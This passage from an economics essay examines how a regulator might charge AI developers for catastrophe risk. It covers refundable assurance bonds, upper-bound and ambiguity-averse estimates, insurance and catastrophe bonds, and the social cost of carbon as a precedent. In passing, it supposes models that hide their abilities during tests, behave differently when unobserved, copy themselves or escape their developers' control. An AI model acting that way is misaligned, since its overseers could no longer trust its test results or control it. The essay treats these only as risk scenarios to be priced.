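Costanza and Perrings (1990), in *A flexible assurance bonding system for improved environmental management*, proposed collecting the upper bound as a refundable deposit, which they called an environmental assurance bond. A firm would pay ordinary charges for the damage it is known to cause. It would also deposit money equal to the best current estimate of the largest damage it might cause, and this deposit would earn interest in escrow. The firm would get the deposit back only if it proved that the damage had not happened or would not happen.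 Otherwise the money would pay for repairs and compensation.

The largest damage from AI in this example is $8,200 trillion, about 4,700 times Anthropic's value after its first day of trading. No developer could deposit that much, so requiring a bond for the full amount would amount to a ban. A workable version would multiply the damage by an upper bound on the probability of catastrophe that the training run adds. If the total risk is 70% and the run's share of it is 1 in 100,000, the bound is 7 in a million and the deposit is $57.4 billion.

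Suppose evidence then lowers the bound in stages. The developer's deposit earns 4% a year in the account but could earn 10% elsewhere, so the developer loses 6% of the deposit each year.

| Time | Upper bound, in a million | Deposit required | Refund | Lost return until the next review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 7 | $57.4 billion | None | $3.4 billion |
| After 1 year | 4 | $32.8 billion | $24.6 billion | $3.9 billion |
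| After 3 years | 2 | $16.4 billion | $16.4 billion | $2.0 billion |
| After 5 years | 0 | None | $16.4 billion | None |

The deposit costs the developer $9.3 billion in total, less than the $13.3 billion it would pay under a non-refundable charge based on the mean. Costanza and Cornwell expected the difference in returns to be minimal on average, in which case the deposit would cost almost nothing. A refundable deposit based on an upper bound may therefore deter the developer less than a non-refundable charge based on the mean.

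A full refund also makes less sense for AI than for a chemical. It is often unclear whether a chemical does any harm at all, and years of use can settle that. A training run is closer to a gamble, and the developer still owes something for the risk it took even if no catastrophe follows. A regulator could keep the mean charge of $13.3 billion as a final payment and treat only the other $44.1 billion as a deposit.

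In *Limits to Environmental Bonds*, Shogren, Herriges and Govindasamy (1991) compare these deposits with bonds that employers might demand from workers. They identify three limits: moral hazard, liquidity constraints and legal restrictions.

Liquidity would be a serious problem for AI companies. If Anthropic had to make deposits for two runs before receiving its first refund, they would take 78% of the funds it had available at the end of September. Costanza and Cornwell reply that a business that can't carry the financial responsibility should not pass the risk to the public, and that small firms could band together. Kysar suggests that firms could borrow against their deposits or pay a surety company to guarantee the bond. Costanza and Cornwell put the usual fee at 1% to 5% of the bond, which would be $0.6 billion to $2.9 billion here.

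Surety companies would be little help with extinction, though. A company that would pay only if everyone were dead has no financial reason to study the risk or to charge much for covering it. Surety companies might refuse to cover survivable disasters, which Kysar notes is one way they respond to long-term, uncertain risks. The Congressional Budget Office's *Bonding for Reclaiming Federal Lands* (2003) describes a shrinking supply of surety bonds even for restoring land after mining and drilling.

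Moral hazard can affect whoever holds the money. An employer who holds a worker's bond can gain by accusing the worker of shirking, and a regulator who holds a developer's deposit could gain by finding the model dangerous for another year. Perrings's version would make this worse, because it uses the interest to fund public research. At 4% interest, a $57.4 billion deposit yields $2.3 billion a year, and scientists who recommended a refund might lose their own grants. Costanza and Cornwell suggest an independent agency to run the scheme and a quasi-judicial body to settle disputes over refunds, which should help if neither receives the interest.

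In practice, regulators have more often asked for too little. Kysar describes the Summitville mine in Colorado, whose owners posted a bond of about $5 million and then went bankrupt, leaving a clean-up that cost more than $150 million. Indonesia set its bonds for logging companies at a fraction of the cost of replanting, and many companies gave up the money instead of restoring the forest. But in a 2001 review of American rules that make polluters show they can pay, Boyd concluded that the rules had significantly improved cost recovery and deterrence.

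### What could trigger a refund?

Evidence sometimes lowers cautious estimates. Resources' *Has risk assessment become too conservative?* reports that proposed reappraisals of substances such as arsenic and dioxin had all lowered the estimated risk, generally by about a factor of 10. The same reduction in the AI estimate would return $51.7 billion of the $57.4 billion. But toxicologists can study exposed workers and laboratory animals, and there is no comparable way to study extinction.

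The absence of a catastrophe so far is very weak evidence that a run carries no risk. Suppose a regulator thinks a run is equally likely to have no risk or a risk of 7 in a million. The world is nearly certain to survive in either case, so its survival raises the probability of no risk from 50% to only about 50.0002%. A developer could still deserve a refund later if the danger has passed. Withdrawing a model and deleting every copy ends the risk from running it, unless someone has stolen a copy or the model has already helped to build a more dangerous successor.

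Tests could rule out particular paths to disaster, for instance by showing that a model can't copy itself to other computers. But a deposit based on the most worried experts' estimates falls only if those experts accept the result, and someone who believes that a capable model could hide its abilities during a test has a good reason not to accept it.

A developer could also present a general argument that its model is safe. By the reasoning of Ord and colleagues, if the argument has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and the risk is 7 in a million if it is, the overall risk is 7 in a billion. The deposit would then fall to $57 million. Few arguments about AI deserve that much confidence, but even a 1-in-10 chance of a flaw would reduce the deposit to $5.7 billion. To reduce the deposit on this basis, the regulator would have to override the panel's most pessimistic members with its own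 judgment of the argument, and the charge would no longer be an upper bound in the original sense.

*Can environmental bonds manage policy-induced risks?* (Smith, 2022) proposes a bond that the firm loses only if a specified outcome occurs within a set period. Nobody has to prove fault. For AI, the outcome could be a survivable warning event, such as a model escaping its developer's control, but it can't be extinction. This gives a clear rule for refunds, but the bond would discourage catastrophes only to the extent that precautions against the warning event also work against catastrophes.

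### Distorted priorities

Nichols and Zeckhauser's main objection is that cautious estimates exaggerate some risks more than others. In their example, substance A is really twice as dangerous as substance B, but regulators overestimate A's risk by a factor of two and B's by a factor of 10. B then looks two and a half times as dangerous as A.

The same thing could happen with training runs. Suppose a familiar design has an expected added risk of 2 in a million and an upper bound of 4 in a million. A new design has an expected risk of only 1 in a million, but because few people have studied it, its upper bound is 10 in a million. With a harm of $8,200 trillion, a charge based on the upper bound would be $32.8 billion for the familiar design and $82 billion for the new one, so the developer would pay about $49 billion more to use the safer design.

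Costanza and Cornwell expect bonds to encourage cleaner technologies, and over several years they might be right. The developer of the new design could study the design and recover most of the deposit. But it would have to raise the $82 billion first, and it might use the familiar design instead.

A cautious rule also distorts government priorities by pushing spending towards the least understood hazards. Nichols and Zeckhauser note that estimates of the lives air bags would save were considered very far apart if they differed by a factor of two, while estimates for carcinogens routinely differed by factors of 100 or more. Based on the researchers' answers, a government that used the 95th percentile for AI and the mean for pandemics would count an expected death from AI 4.3 times as heavily as one from a pandemic.

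Nichols and Zeckhauser reject the argument that upper bounds are justified because most people dislike risk. They compare two chemicals. One has a known cancer risk of 1 in 10,000 for each year of exposure. The other has a 95% chance of being harmless and a 5% chance of carrying a risk of 1 in 1,000, so its overall risk is 1 in 20,000. An upper bound favours the first chemical, even though it is twice as likely as the second to cause cancer. Risk aversion doesn't make the first chemical the better choice, because both have the same two possible outcomes, cancer or no cancer.

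Nichols and Zeckhauser are also sceptical that 1,000 deaths in one accident are worse than 1,000 separate deaths. They would use the expected value of the risk and leave such judgments to policymakers. Many people will disagree with them about extinction, which would also end humanity's future. Even then, the extra concern should be counted in the value placed on the harm, where voters can see it and argue about it. A National Academies committee was more sympathetic to caution in 1983. It said that where science gives no basis for choosing between assumptions, the most conservative one may be appropriate.

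### Multiplying cautious inputs

A charge is calculated by multiplying several uncertain numbers, so an official who chooses a cautious value for each will end up with a far more cautious result than intended. Nichols and Zeckhauser point out that if a risk depends on five independent factors and an assessor doubles each one, the estimate is 32 times too high. They also cite an analysis of a dry-cleaning fluid that tried only two values for each of three factors and found that the highest estimate was 35,000 times the lowest.

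The same happens with percentiles. Suppose three independent inputs have lognormal distributions with the same σ. Each 95th percentile lies 1.645σ above the median on a logarithmic scale, so their product lies 3 × 1.645σ above. But independent errors partly cancel out, and the standard deviation of the product is only √3 × σ. The result is

(3 × 1.645σ) / (√3 × σ) = 2.85

standard deviations above the median. This is about the 99.8th percentile, which the true value would exceed only once in about 450 cases.

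The inputs for the training run are the total risk, the run's share of that risk and the value of the harm. The table uses the typical spreads from the earlier example, where the spreads for the share and the harm were invented.

| Input | Median | Typical spread | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total risk | 5% | Factor of 5 | 71% |
| Run's share | 1 in 100,000 | Factor of 10 | 1 in 2,300 |
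| Value of the harm | $8,200 trillion | Factor of 5 | $116,000 trillion |
| Charge from multiplying the column | $4.1 billion | | $36 trillion |

The actual 95th percentile of the charge is about $840 billion. Multiplying the three cautious inputs gives a figure more than 40 times as high, although each input looks reasonable by itself. The gap is smaller if the errors in the inputs tend to go in the same direction, and it disappears if they are perfectly correlated. A regulator that wants an upper bound should calculate the charge using the full distribution of every input, then apply the bound once, to the result.

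### Who is on the panel?

Removing one expert from a large panel could change the highest credible estimate much more in AI than in most fields, because a few well-known people are almost certain of disaster. Among the prominent people quoted earlier, Roman Yampolskiy has the highest estimate, at 99.99%, and the next highest is the top of Dario Amodei's range, at 25%. Even if both figures referred to extinction, leaving out Yampolskiy would cut the charge from $82 billion to $20.5 billion.

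A high percentile is less sensitive than the maximum, but it can still jump when the panel changes slightly. On a panel of 100 people, the 95th percentile is roughly the sixth-highest answer. If four members say 99.99% and everyone else says 20%, the charge is $16.4 billion. Replacing two of the members who say 20% with two who say 99.99% raises it to $82 billion, while a charge based on the mean rises by only $1.3 billion. Moulin's theorem protects a fixed percentile against members who misreport their views, but not against an official who chooses the members.

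The regulator could admit only estimates that meet some standard of evidence. Kysar cites an American rule that made agencies consider unlikely catastrophes in environmental reviews if the analysis was "supported by credible scientific evidence" and "not based on pure conjecture". People who disagree about AI would also disagree about what meets that test, since a sceptic could call every extinction scenario conjecture and a worried expert could say the same of any claim that the systems will be safe. Excluding people because their numbers are high would defeat the purpose of an upper bound, so the regulator should set the rules for whom to include before it sees anyone's estimate.

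Near-certainty about doom also doesn't imply that the charge on a single run should be very high. Suppose there are 100,000 equally dangerous runs with independent risks. If the total risk is 70%, cancelling one run lowers it by 3.6 in a million, which is worth $29.6 billion. If the total risk is 99.99%, cancelling one run lowers it by only 9 in a billion, which is worth $76 million, because one of the other runs would almost certainly kill everyone anyway. An expert who believes the risk is 99.99% has a strong reason to want all the runs stopped, but much less reason to care about the charge on any one of them.

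## How would an ambiguity-averse charge be calculated?

Using an upper bound lets the most worried experts set the charge. A milder option is to start from the mean estimate and add an amount because the experts disagree. The argument for this addition goes back to a puzzle that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961.

*Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* (Machina and Siniscalchi, 2013) describes Ellsberg's best-known example. An urn contains 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Most people would rather bet $100 on red than on black, but most would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No set of probabilities fits both choices, because the first implies that red is more likely than black and the second implies the opposite. Both preferred bets have known odds, one in three for red and two in three for black or yellow. Economists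 call this preference for known odds ambiguity aversion.

If half of experts put the risk at 0.1% and half at 25%, roughly where the two sides of the structured debate began, the mean estimate is about 12.6%. An ambiguity-averse government would regard this disagreement as worse than a known risk of 12.6% and would charge more for it. Economists have several rules for deciding how much more.

### Three rules

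Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989) proposed judging each action by its worst expected result:

V(f) = min E_P[u(f)], over all P in C

Here f is an action, u measures how good each outcome is, and C is the set of probabilities that the decision-maker takes seriously. For a charge, the worst probability in C is the highest, so if the estimates are 0.1% and 25%, the charge would be based on 25%.

This gives the upper bound when C covers the full range of the experts' answers, but C can be narrower. Suppose a regulator is sure that the worried expert deserves a weight between 40% and 60%. The highest average these weights allow is 15.0%, the same result as the rule in the first section, which went a fifth of the way from the mean to the highest estimate.

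A weighted mix of the worst and best cases is less extreme:

p* = α × p_max + (1 − α) × p_min

With 70% of the weight on the worst case, the two estimates give 17.5%. The formula is simple, but it ignores any estimates between the lowest and the highest. For the five estimates in the first section, which ran from 0.5 to 35 in a million, the result would be the same whether the other three were 1 or 30 in a million.

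Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, use all the estimates:

V(f) = E_μ[φ(E_π[u(f)])]

The inner expectation is the result to expect if one particular expert, with probabilities π, is right. The function φ is a curve that makes bad expected results count for more than equally large good ones. The outer expectation averages over the experts, using weights μ for how credible each one is. If φ is exponential, so that aversion to ambiguity doesn't change with wealth, and the only outcome that matters is a single catastrophe, the rule becomes

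p* = (1/k) × ln E[exp(kp)]

where k measures the strength of the aversion. With k = 10, exp(kp) is 12.18 for the worried expert and 1.01 for the sceptic. The average is 6.60, its logarithm is 1.887, and dividing by 10 gives 18.9%.

The table applies each rule to the training run from the earlier example, where the charge is the total risk times $82 billion. The last two columns add a third expert, whose estimate is 99.99% and whose weight is 1%.

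| Rule | Two estimates | Charge | With the third expert | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 12.6% | $10.3 billion | 13.4% | $11.0 billion |
| 70/30 mix | 17.5% | $14.4 billion | 70.0% | $57.4 billion |
| Smooth rule, k = 10 | 18.9% | $15.5 billion | 54.2% | $44.5 billion |
| Worst case | 25% | $20.5 billion | 99.99% | $82.0 billion |

Adding the third expert barely changes the mean, but it nearly triples the smooth charge and raises the other two charges about fourfold. A regulator could leave such experts out of C, but the choice of whom to include would then determine most of the charge. The smooth rule at least allows the regulator to give them less weight. With a weight of one in 10,000 instead of one in 100, the third expert would raise the smooth figure only from 18.9% to about 21.7%.

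The result also depends on the parameters. With 90% of the weight on the worst case, the mix of the original two estimates gives 22.5%. The smooth rule gives 13.3% with k = 1 and 24.3% with k = 100. As k grows, the result approaches the worst case, which Klibanoff and colleagues describe as the extreme of infinite ambiguity aversion.

The smooth rule has the advantage of separating beliefs from tastes. Experts could supply the estimates, a regulator could assign the weights, and a legislature could choose k. To find k, an official could ask legislators what known risk they would consider as bad as an equal chance that the risk is 0.1% or 25%. An answer of 18.9% means a k of 10, and an answer of 15% means a k of a little over 3. I expect legislators' answers would vary a lot, but they can at least understand the question.

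### What the smooth rule applies to

With k = 10, an even split between 0.1% and 1% gives 0.56%, hardly more than the mean of 0.55%, even though one expert's estimate is ten times the other's. The amount added to the mean is roughly k/2 times the variance of the estimates, so it depends on the absolute gap between them. This is a problem for a charge on a single training run, because one run adds very little risk.

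In the example, the run accounts for one part in 100,000 of the total risk, so the two experts would put its added risk at one in 100 million and 2.5 in a million. If the regulator applies the smooth rule directly to these numbers, still with k = 10, the loading is about $64,000 on a charge of $10.3 billion, and ambiguity aversion has almost no effect. If the regulator instead applies the rule to the total risk and then takes the run's share, the charge is the $15.5 billion in the table.

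Neither method is quite right. The run adds to a danger that already exists, so its charge should equal the amount by which it raises the smooth figure for the total risk. That calls for a different formula:

p* = E[p × exp(kp)] / E[exp(kp)]

This is a weighted mean in which the worried expert's weight has risen from 50% to 92%. It gives an estimate of 23.1% and a charge of $18.9 billion. A law that specified "the smooth rule with k = 10" could therefore lead to a charge of $10.3 billion, $15.5 billion or $18.9 billion, depending on how officials read it.

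The derivation also shows that k equals the aversion per dollar of expected loss multiplied by the value of the harm. A regulator with the same attitude to ambiguity who valued the harm twice as highly would have to double k as well, so the charge would more than double.

### Belief and plausibility

All of these rules start from experts' probabilities. Lohn (2026) thinks a single probability is the wrong thing to ask for. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published in May, illustrates the point with a die. You have seen three of its six sides, one with a star and two blank. What should you say about the chance of rolling a star?

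Lohn gives three reasonable answers for the probability of a star. "Belief" measures the evidence for a star, and it is 1/6 because you know of one star among six sides. "Plausibility" is 1 minus the evidence against a star, and it is 4/6 because only two sides are certainly blank. The difference between belief and plausibility measures your ignorance. The third answer is 1/3, which you get by guessing that the hidden sides resemble the ones you have seen.

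An expert can express a view of the risk as three numbers that add up to one: certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. The estimated probability is the first number divided by the sum of the first two. An estimate of 25% could come from an expert who knows everything relevant or from one who knows almost nothing.

| Certain of catastrophe | Certain of no catastrophe | Ignorance | Probability | Charge from belief | Charge from plausibility |
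|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 25% | $20.5 billion | $20.5 billion |
| 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 25% | $82 million | $81.8 billion |

The same method can make a large disagreement look smaller. Lohn shows that sceptics who say 0.1% and concerned experts who say 25% could have the same belief in catastrophe, 0.05%, and disagree only about the evidence against it and how much they don't know. This is only a mathematical possibility, because nobody asked the participants in the debate whether it was true of them. Lohn thinks their stated reasons suggest that they also differed about the evidence for catastrophe.

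Neither belief nor plausibility looks suitable by itself as the base estimate. A charge based on belief would be lowest for the technologies that people understand least, while one based on plausibility would be close to its maximum for almost anything new. A plausibility-based charge would also rise when a regulator trusted an expert less. Lohn suggests that an analyst who considers an expert only 30% reliable should move the other 70% to ignorance. If the expert had assigned 20% to catastrophe and 80% to no catastrophe, this would raise the plausibility of catastrophe from 20% to 76%, even though the regulator had learned nothing about AI.

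The charge also depends on how experts' estimates are combined. Lohn gives the example of two experts who put the risk of catastrophe at 15% and 20%. If the rest of each expert's view is ignorance, their combined belief is 32% and the plausibility is 100%. If the rest is certainty that no catastrophe will happen, Dempster's rule gives 4.2% for both belief and plausibility. This is lower than either expert's estimate because the rule treats their views as independent evidence that no catastrophe will happen. Yager's rule, which counts the conflict between them as ignorance, gives a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%. Depending on the interpretation, the charge for the run could be anything from $2.5 billion to $82 billion. Lohn acknowledges that such varied results are an important shortcoming, but the brief is meant to improve discussion of risk rather than to price it.

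A regulator could use belief and plausibility as the best and worst cases in the weighted mix. With 70% of the weight on plausibility, the mix is 25% for the expert who knows everything relevant and 69.8% for the one who knows almost nothing. This is a fairly pure form of ambiguity aversion, since the loading depends only on ignorance. Lohn warns that belief and plausibility aren't always limits on the probability, particularly when experts conflict. Someone would also have to choose the 70%, and experts would have to put numbers on their own ignorance, which few of them have practised.

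### Is there a right number?

The essay *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* goes further and argues that no single probability is correct for an event like this. Astronomers can agree on the chance that a large asteroid will hit the Earth because observations of its orbit eventually outweigh whatever they believed at the start. But even people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe predict quiet years before it happens. Each quiet year therefore fits their view about as well as it fits the view of people who expect safety, and does little to resolve the dispute.

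New evidence can even push people's estimates further apart. Suppose a model finds many unknown security flaws in software. Someone who worries about controlling AI may take this as a sign that abilities are growing faster than safeguards. Someone else may see a warning that will prompt governments to act in time, and lower their estimate of the risk. The essay concludes that the evidence supports only a range of probabilities, and that a precise figure mostly reflects the framework a person started with.

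The essay's other argument is that if catastrophe means the permanent loss of humanity's potential, no finite simulation of the future can confirm it, because humanity might recover after the simulation stops. This is much less of a problem for a charge if catastrophe is defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, because the deaths can be counted when the five years end.

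The claim about evidence is stronger, though the essay overstates it by suggesting that a thousand safe years would change nothing. Many worried experts expect disaster this century, and they would look wrong long before then. Still, a government has to set its charges within a few years and can't assume the experts will agree by then. The worst-case rule and the weighted mix both need a range of probabilities, so the essay is a reason to use one of them, but it doesn't help in choosing α.

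It also doesn't justify charging nothing. A charge of zero is right only if the added risk is zero, and zero is as precise an estimate as any other. The essay's remedy is for rival camps to agree beforehand on observable precursors, such as an AI system illicitly acquiring $100 million of computing resources, and on which way each precursor would move their estimates.

### What insurers do

Insurers have long had to price risks that experts dispute. In *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure*, Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros (1993) asked actuaries, underwriters and reinsurers to set premiums for a series of risks, some with well-specified probabilities and losses and some without. All three groups were averse to ambiguity. Their premiums also seemed to depend on reference points, such as the expected loss and the danger of insolvency.

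*Risk, Ambiguity, and Insurance* (Hogarth and Kunreuther, 1989) describes earlier experiments in which economically sophisticated people, including professional actuaries, priced the same kinds of insurance as both buyers and sellers. When losses were unlikely, they paid or charged more for ambiguous risks. This aversion weakened as losses became more likely, and buyers preferred ambiguity when the probability was high. Sellers were more averse to ambiguity than buyers.

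Such experiments show what people say they would charge for hypothetical contracts, but they don't supply a formula. In *Catastrophe insurance decision making when the science is uncertain*, Bradley found only one explicit application of an ambiguity rule to insurers' decisions, by Dietz and Walker. In their model, an insurer maximises expected profit while keeping its chance of ruin below a limit. It estimates that chance with a weighted average of the best and worst cases. An insurer that puts more weight on the worst case holds more capital and passes the cost on to any customer whose contract makes ruin more likely.

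Suppose a contract has an expected loss of $200 million a year, and a pessimistic hurricane model that might be right leads the insurer to hold an extra $2 billion of capital. If investors want 8% a year on that capital, the premium rises by $160 million, or 80% of the expected loss. This loading depends on how much the models disagree and on how the contract fits with the insurer's other business. Economists have applied this approach to conflicting models of hurricane damage in Florida and Dominica. An insurer that simply blends the models can price as though it liked ambiguity.

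Many insurers would rather not price AI risk at all. Allen reports that more than 60 American property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and that state commissioners had approved over 80% of the requests to exclude AI damage from corporate policies. OpenAI reportedly has cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, while the specialist policies available to other companies cover at most $25 million to $50 million. The Geneva Association, an industry body, judged that generative AI fails three of the nine standard tests of insurability outright.

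Ambiguity only partly explains why insurers have withdrawn. A fault in one widely used model could produce thousands of claims on the same day, which would bankrupt an insurer even if it knew the exact probability. Insurers also can't see how their customers use AI. A regulator therefore can't infer from their withdrawal that they estimate the risk to be high, but the withdrawal does suggest that a compulsory premium would be hard to set from market prices.

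### A market price from bonds

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes selling the risk to investors instead, through catastrophe bonds like those that cover hurricanes. Investors put money into a special company, which keeps it in safe assets, and the AI developer pays them a yearly coupon. If a defined disaster happens, some or all of the investors' money goes towards the damage. The trigger could be a court award, a measurable event such as an AI system gaining unauthorised resources, or industry-wide losses reaching a set total.

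The article expects investors to lose an average of 2% of their money each year. They would want that back plus four to six times as much again, because the risk is so uncertain:

coupon = 2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%

The AI bonds would cost developers five to seven times the expected loss, compared with roughly two to five times for existing catastrophe bonds and one and a half times the mean under the smooth rule in the example above. If five leading developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds could cover $350 million to $500 million of damage.

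A coupon is a price that investors have backed with their own money, but it is hard to convert into a probability. Suppose the bonds sell at 12%. The implied expected loss is 2% a year with a multiple of five and 4% with a multiple of two, and the price alone doesn't reveal which multiple is right. AI shares would probably crash after a disaster, so investors would also demand extra return for losing money at a bad time. A regulator who used the coupon as a probability would mistake that extra return for a higher chance of disaster. The article says that if nobody bought the bonds at plausible prices, the risk might be higher than developers or regulators had assumed. That is possible, but investors might also stay away because they dislike ambiguity.

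The bigger limitation is that the bond market would be too small to cover the worst disasters. Even a mature market of $5 billion, which the article describes as possible within years, would cover less than a millionth of the $8,200 trillion harm in the worked example. Investors, like surety companies, have no reason to price extinction, so the bonds could help only with survivable accidents. The article also proposes a surcharge based on independent safety audits, which might make developers more careful in ways that also reduce the larger risk.

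### Asking underwriters to price stories

Underwriters might be more willing to price a specific disaster than "AI risk" in general. The American terrorism insurance programme already does something like this. In its 2024 request for data, it asked insurers to estimate their likely losses from a car bomb that spreads 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta, with the wind blowing from the south-west. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending the exercise to AI.

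In their procedure, an agency writes a detailed story of a catastrophe. One of their examples is a terrorist who uses AI to design a nerve agent, makes five vials of it in a borrowed laboratory and leaves traces in 20 New York subway cars, which 5,000 people then use. Underwriters estimate how often such an event would occur and how much damage it would do. The agency combines these estimates with data on disasters that have really happened, publishes the results and writes another story. For each kind of disaster, the expected yearly loss is

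expected loss = frequency × average damage

Carpenter and colleagues show mathematically that an analyst who looks only at past disasters will underestimate the risk. They want someone other than the author of a frightening story to estimate how likely it is. They think the method could reduce excessive fear as well as complacency, because an implausible story looks less likely once someone has to spell out each step.

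This would suit a charge better than a survey about doom by 2100, because the stories could concern what one particular model can do. But the terrorism programme asks insurers to estimate losses, not probabilities, so it is a precedent for only half of the procedure. Carpenter and colleagues admit that no later event shows whether the underwriters' answers were right. In their model, random errors make the result noisier without biasing it, but that is because they assume the errors average out to zero.

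The experiments on underwriters give some reason to doubt this. If underwriters quote higher numbers when a risk is ambiguous, their "probabilities" may already include a loading for ambiguity, and a government that applied the smooth rule would add a second one. The government could ask underwriters separately for their best guess and for the premium they would want, and use only the guess.

A story as detailed as an attack on 20 particular subway cars on one February morning has almost no chance of happening exactly as written, so underwriters have to price the whole class of similar attacks. The agency has to make sure that no two classes overlap. The total will still leave out disasters that nobody has imagined, however many stories the agency collects.

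### Should a government be ambiguity-averse?

An insurer charges extra for ambiguity mainly to protect its capital. A government doesn't need a charge to stay solvent, because it can tax and borrow after most disasters, and no reserve would help after extinction. If it added the same extra charge as insurers, it would be charging developers for a cost it doesn't have.

A better reason is that the public may be averse to ambiguity. Agencies value a life by what people will pay to avoid small risks, and if people will pay more to avoid a disputed risk than a known one, it seems inconsistent to ignore that preference. In Hogarth and Kunreuther's experiments, buyers were willing to pay more for insurance against unlikely losses when the odds were ambiguous. But they were less averse to ambiguity than sellers, so a loading taken from insurers would also be too high for this purpose. The policies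 were also hypothetical, and pricing one is very different from deciding how much extra to pay to avoid being killed by a poorly understood AI.

Charging more for ambiguity can increase expected deaths. Suppose a developer can choose between two runs of different types, each accounting for one part in 100,000 of the total risk for its type. Everyone agrees that the total risk for one type is 15%, while experts are split between 0.1% and 25% for the other. The developer would pay $12.3 billion for the known type and, with the smooth rule applied to the total risk, $15.5 billion for the disputed type. The charge therefore pushes the developer towards the known type, although it causes about 2,000 more expected deaths. Nichols and Zeckhauser object to upper bounds for this reason, and their objection applies to any loading for ambiguity.

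Ambiguity aversion can also favour building dangerous AI. Suppose a system would add a known 12% risk of catastrophe but remove the risk of a terrible pandemic, which half the experts put at 20% and the other half at zero. The average estimate of the pandemic risk is 10%, so a government that follows the mean would reject the system, while one that follows the worst-case rule would build it to avoid a possible 20% risk. A charge applies ambiguity aversion one-sidedly if it adds a loading for AI's disputed dangers but gives no credit for the disputed dangers AI might remove.

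### Inconsistency over time

The most serious theoretical objection is that ambiguity-averse people plan one thing and then do another. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (*The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, 2009) argue that this leads to behaviour most economists would call absurd. Their example is an urn of 120 balls, of which 40 are black and the rest are red or yellow in an unknown mix.

Suppose someone who follows the worst-case rule can bet on the color of a drawn ball, choosing either "red or yellow" or "black or yellow", and a winning bet pays $10. The first bet has a known two-in-three chance of winning, so it is worth $6.67. The second is worth only $3.33, because there may be no yellow balls. The person therefore plans to take the first bet. Before the bet, somebody looks at the ball and announces that it isn't yellow. The chance of black is now between a third and one, and the chance of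 red is between zero and two-thirds. In the worst case, black is worth $3.33 and red is worth nothing, so the person switches to black. A person who foresaw the switch would pay up to $3.33 not to hear the announcement.

In another of Al-Najjar and Weinstein's examples, the person can pay a fee to improve the prize for yellow. The person's later choice between black and red depends on whether they paid, even though the fee can't be recovered and yellow is no longer possible. Textbooks teach students to ignore such sunk costs.

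The same thing could happen with AI safety research. Suppose everyone agrees that the risk is 10%, so the charge for the run is $8.2 billion. An experiment will test whether models behave differently when they think nobody is watching, and good and bad results are equally likely. But nobody knows what the result will mean, because a dangerous model might be the one most able to produce a good result. The risk could lie entirely in the cases with a good result, entirely in the cases with a bad one, or be split between them in any proportion, so after either result it could be anything from zero to 20%. Under the worst-case rule, the charge doubles to $16.4 billion whatever the experiment finds.

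The developer would have a strong reason to prevent the experiment, and the regulator would know in advance that it would change its mind. A charge based on the mean avoids this problem, because the expected charge after the experiment equals the charge before it. The smooth rule causes a milder version of the problem. *Model and Predictive Uncertainty* (Denti and Pomatto, 2022) gave that rule a new foundation for the special case in which the decision-maker believes that data can reveal the true probabilities. Ambiguity would then be temporary, but it is hard to see what data could reveal the true probability of extinction.

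Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain’t bad*, replies that such behaviour follows from a trade-off that a reasonable person can accept. Nobody can have all three of these in full: the freedom to take any attitude to ambiguity, the ability to make decisions without regard to the past, and the ability to stick to their plans. On this view, the person at the urn still values information, but also values being unable to change their mind, and sometimes values that more. Siniscalchi agrees that a person who fails to foresee the switch, and so ends up with less money whichever ball comes out, is irrational.

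Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, takes a position in between. Nehring agrees that existing theories fail to show that Ellsberg's choices are rational, but thinks a rational person facing ambiguity should look for robust choices, ones that do acceptably well under many different probabilities. Which choices are robust depends on the options available, so some inconsistency between situations is legitimate. The critics, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), grant in *Rejoinder* that standard theory doesn't explain what makes a belief reasonable.

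Siniscalchi's point about commitment is useful for a charge because a government can commit itself by law. The law could set the charge for each possible result before an experiment is run. If the experts agree that a bad result should raise the estimate to 15% and a good one should lower it to 5%, the charge would become $12.3 billion or $4.1 billion, and the experiment would not raise the developer's charge on average. If they can't agree on what the results mean, the law could leave the charge at $8.2 billion. A later legislature might repeal the schedule, and would be most tempted to after a frightening result.

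Al-Najjar and Weinstein also offer an explanation of Ellsberg's choices that supports a limited loading. In ordinary life, the person offering a bet may have rigged it, so people sensibly learn to avoid unknown odds, and they keep doing so even when the urn isn't rigged. A regulator can face the same problem as someone offered a rigged bet, because developers choose which tests to run on their models and which results to hand over. If a developer could resolve a doubt by disclosing its records and hasn't, the regulator has good reason to assume the worse answer and charge for it. The loading should end when the developer discloses the records. It would not apply to the gap between 0.1% and 25%, because developers' records could not close most of it.

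## What have regulators of other uncertain risks done?

Regulators of other disputed risks have used means, medians and upper bounds, and some have switched from one to another. They have mostly used these estimates in safety standards or cost-benefit analyses, so there are few examples of companies paying amounts based on an official risk estimate.

### Carbon dioxide in the United States

The social cost of carbon is the monetary value of the damage done by one extra metric ton of carbon dioxide. Like a risk charge, it puts a price on a small addition to a global danger. The federal government has used it to evaluate regulations but has never charged anyone based on it.

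At first, agencies picked their own values. The *Technical Support Document* (2010) of the Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon lists several. In one rule on fuel economy, the Department of Transportation used $2 a ton for damage inside the United States and $33 for damage worldwide, and also tested $80. In 2008, the Department of Energy used a range of $0 to $20, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published preliminary values of $40 and $68. The first attempt at a common figure, in 2009, produced five values from $5 to $55. Officials picked the middle one, $19, as a central value between $5 and $33.

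For the 2010 values, the working group ran three existing models with the same sets of assumptions about economic growth, emissions and the climate's sensitivity, and weighted the models equally. It told agencies to consider four results.

| Statistic | Discount rate | Damage per ton emitted in 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 5% | $4.70 |
| Average | 3% | $21.40 |
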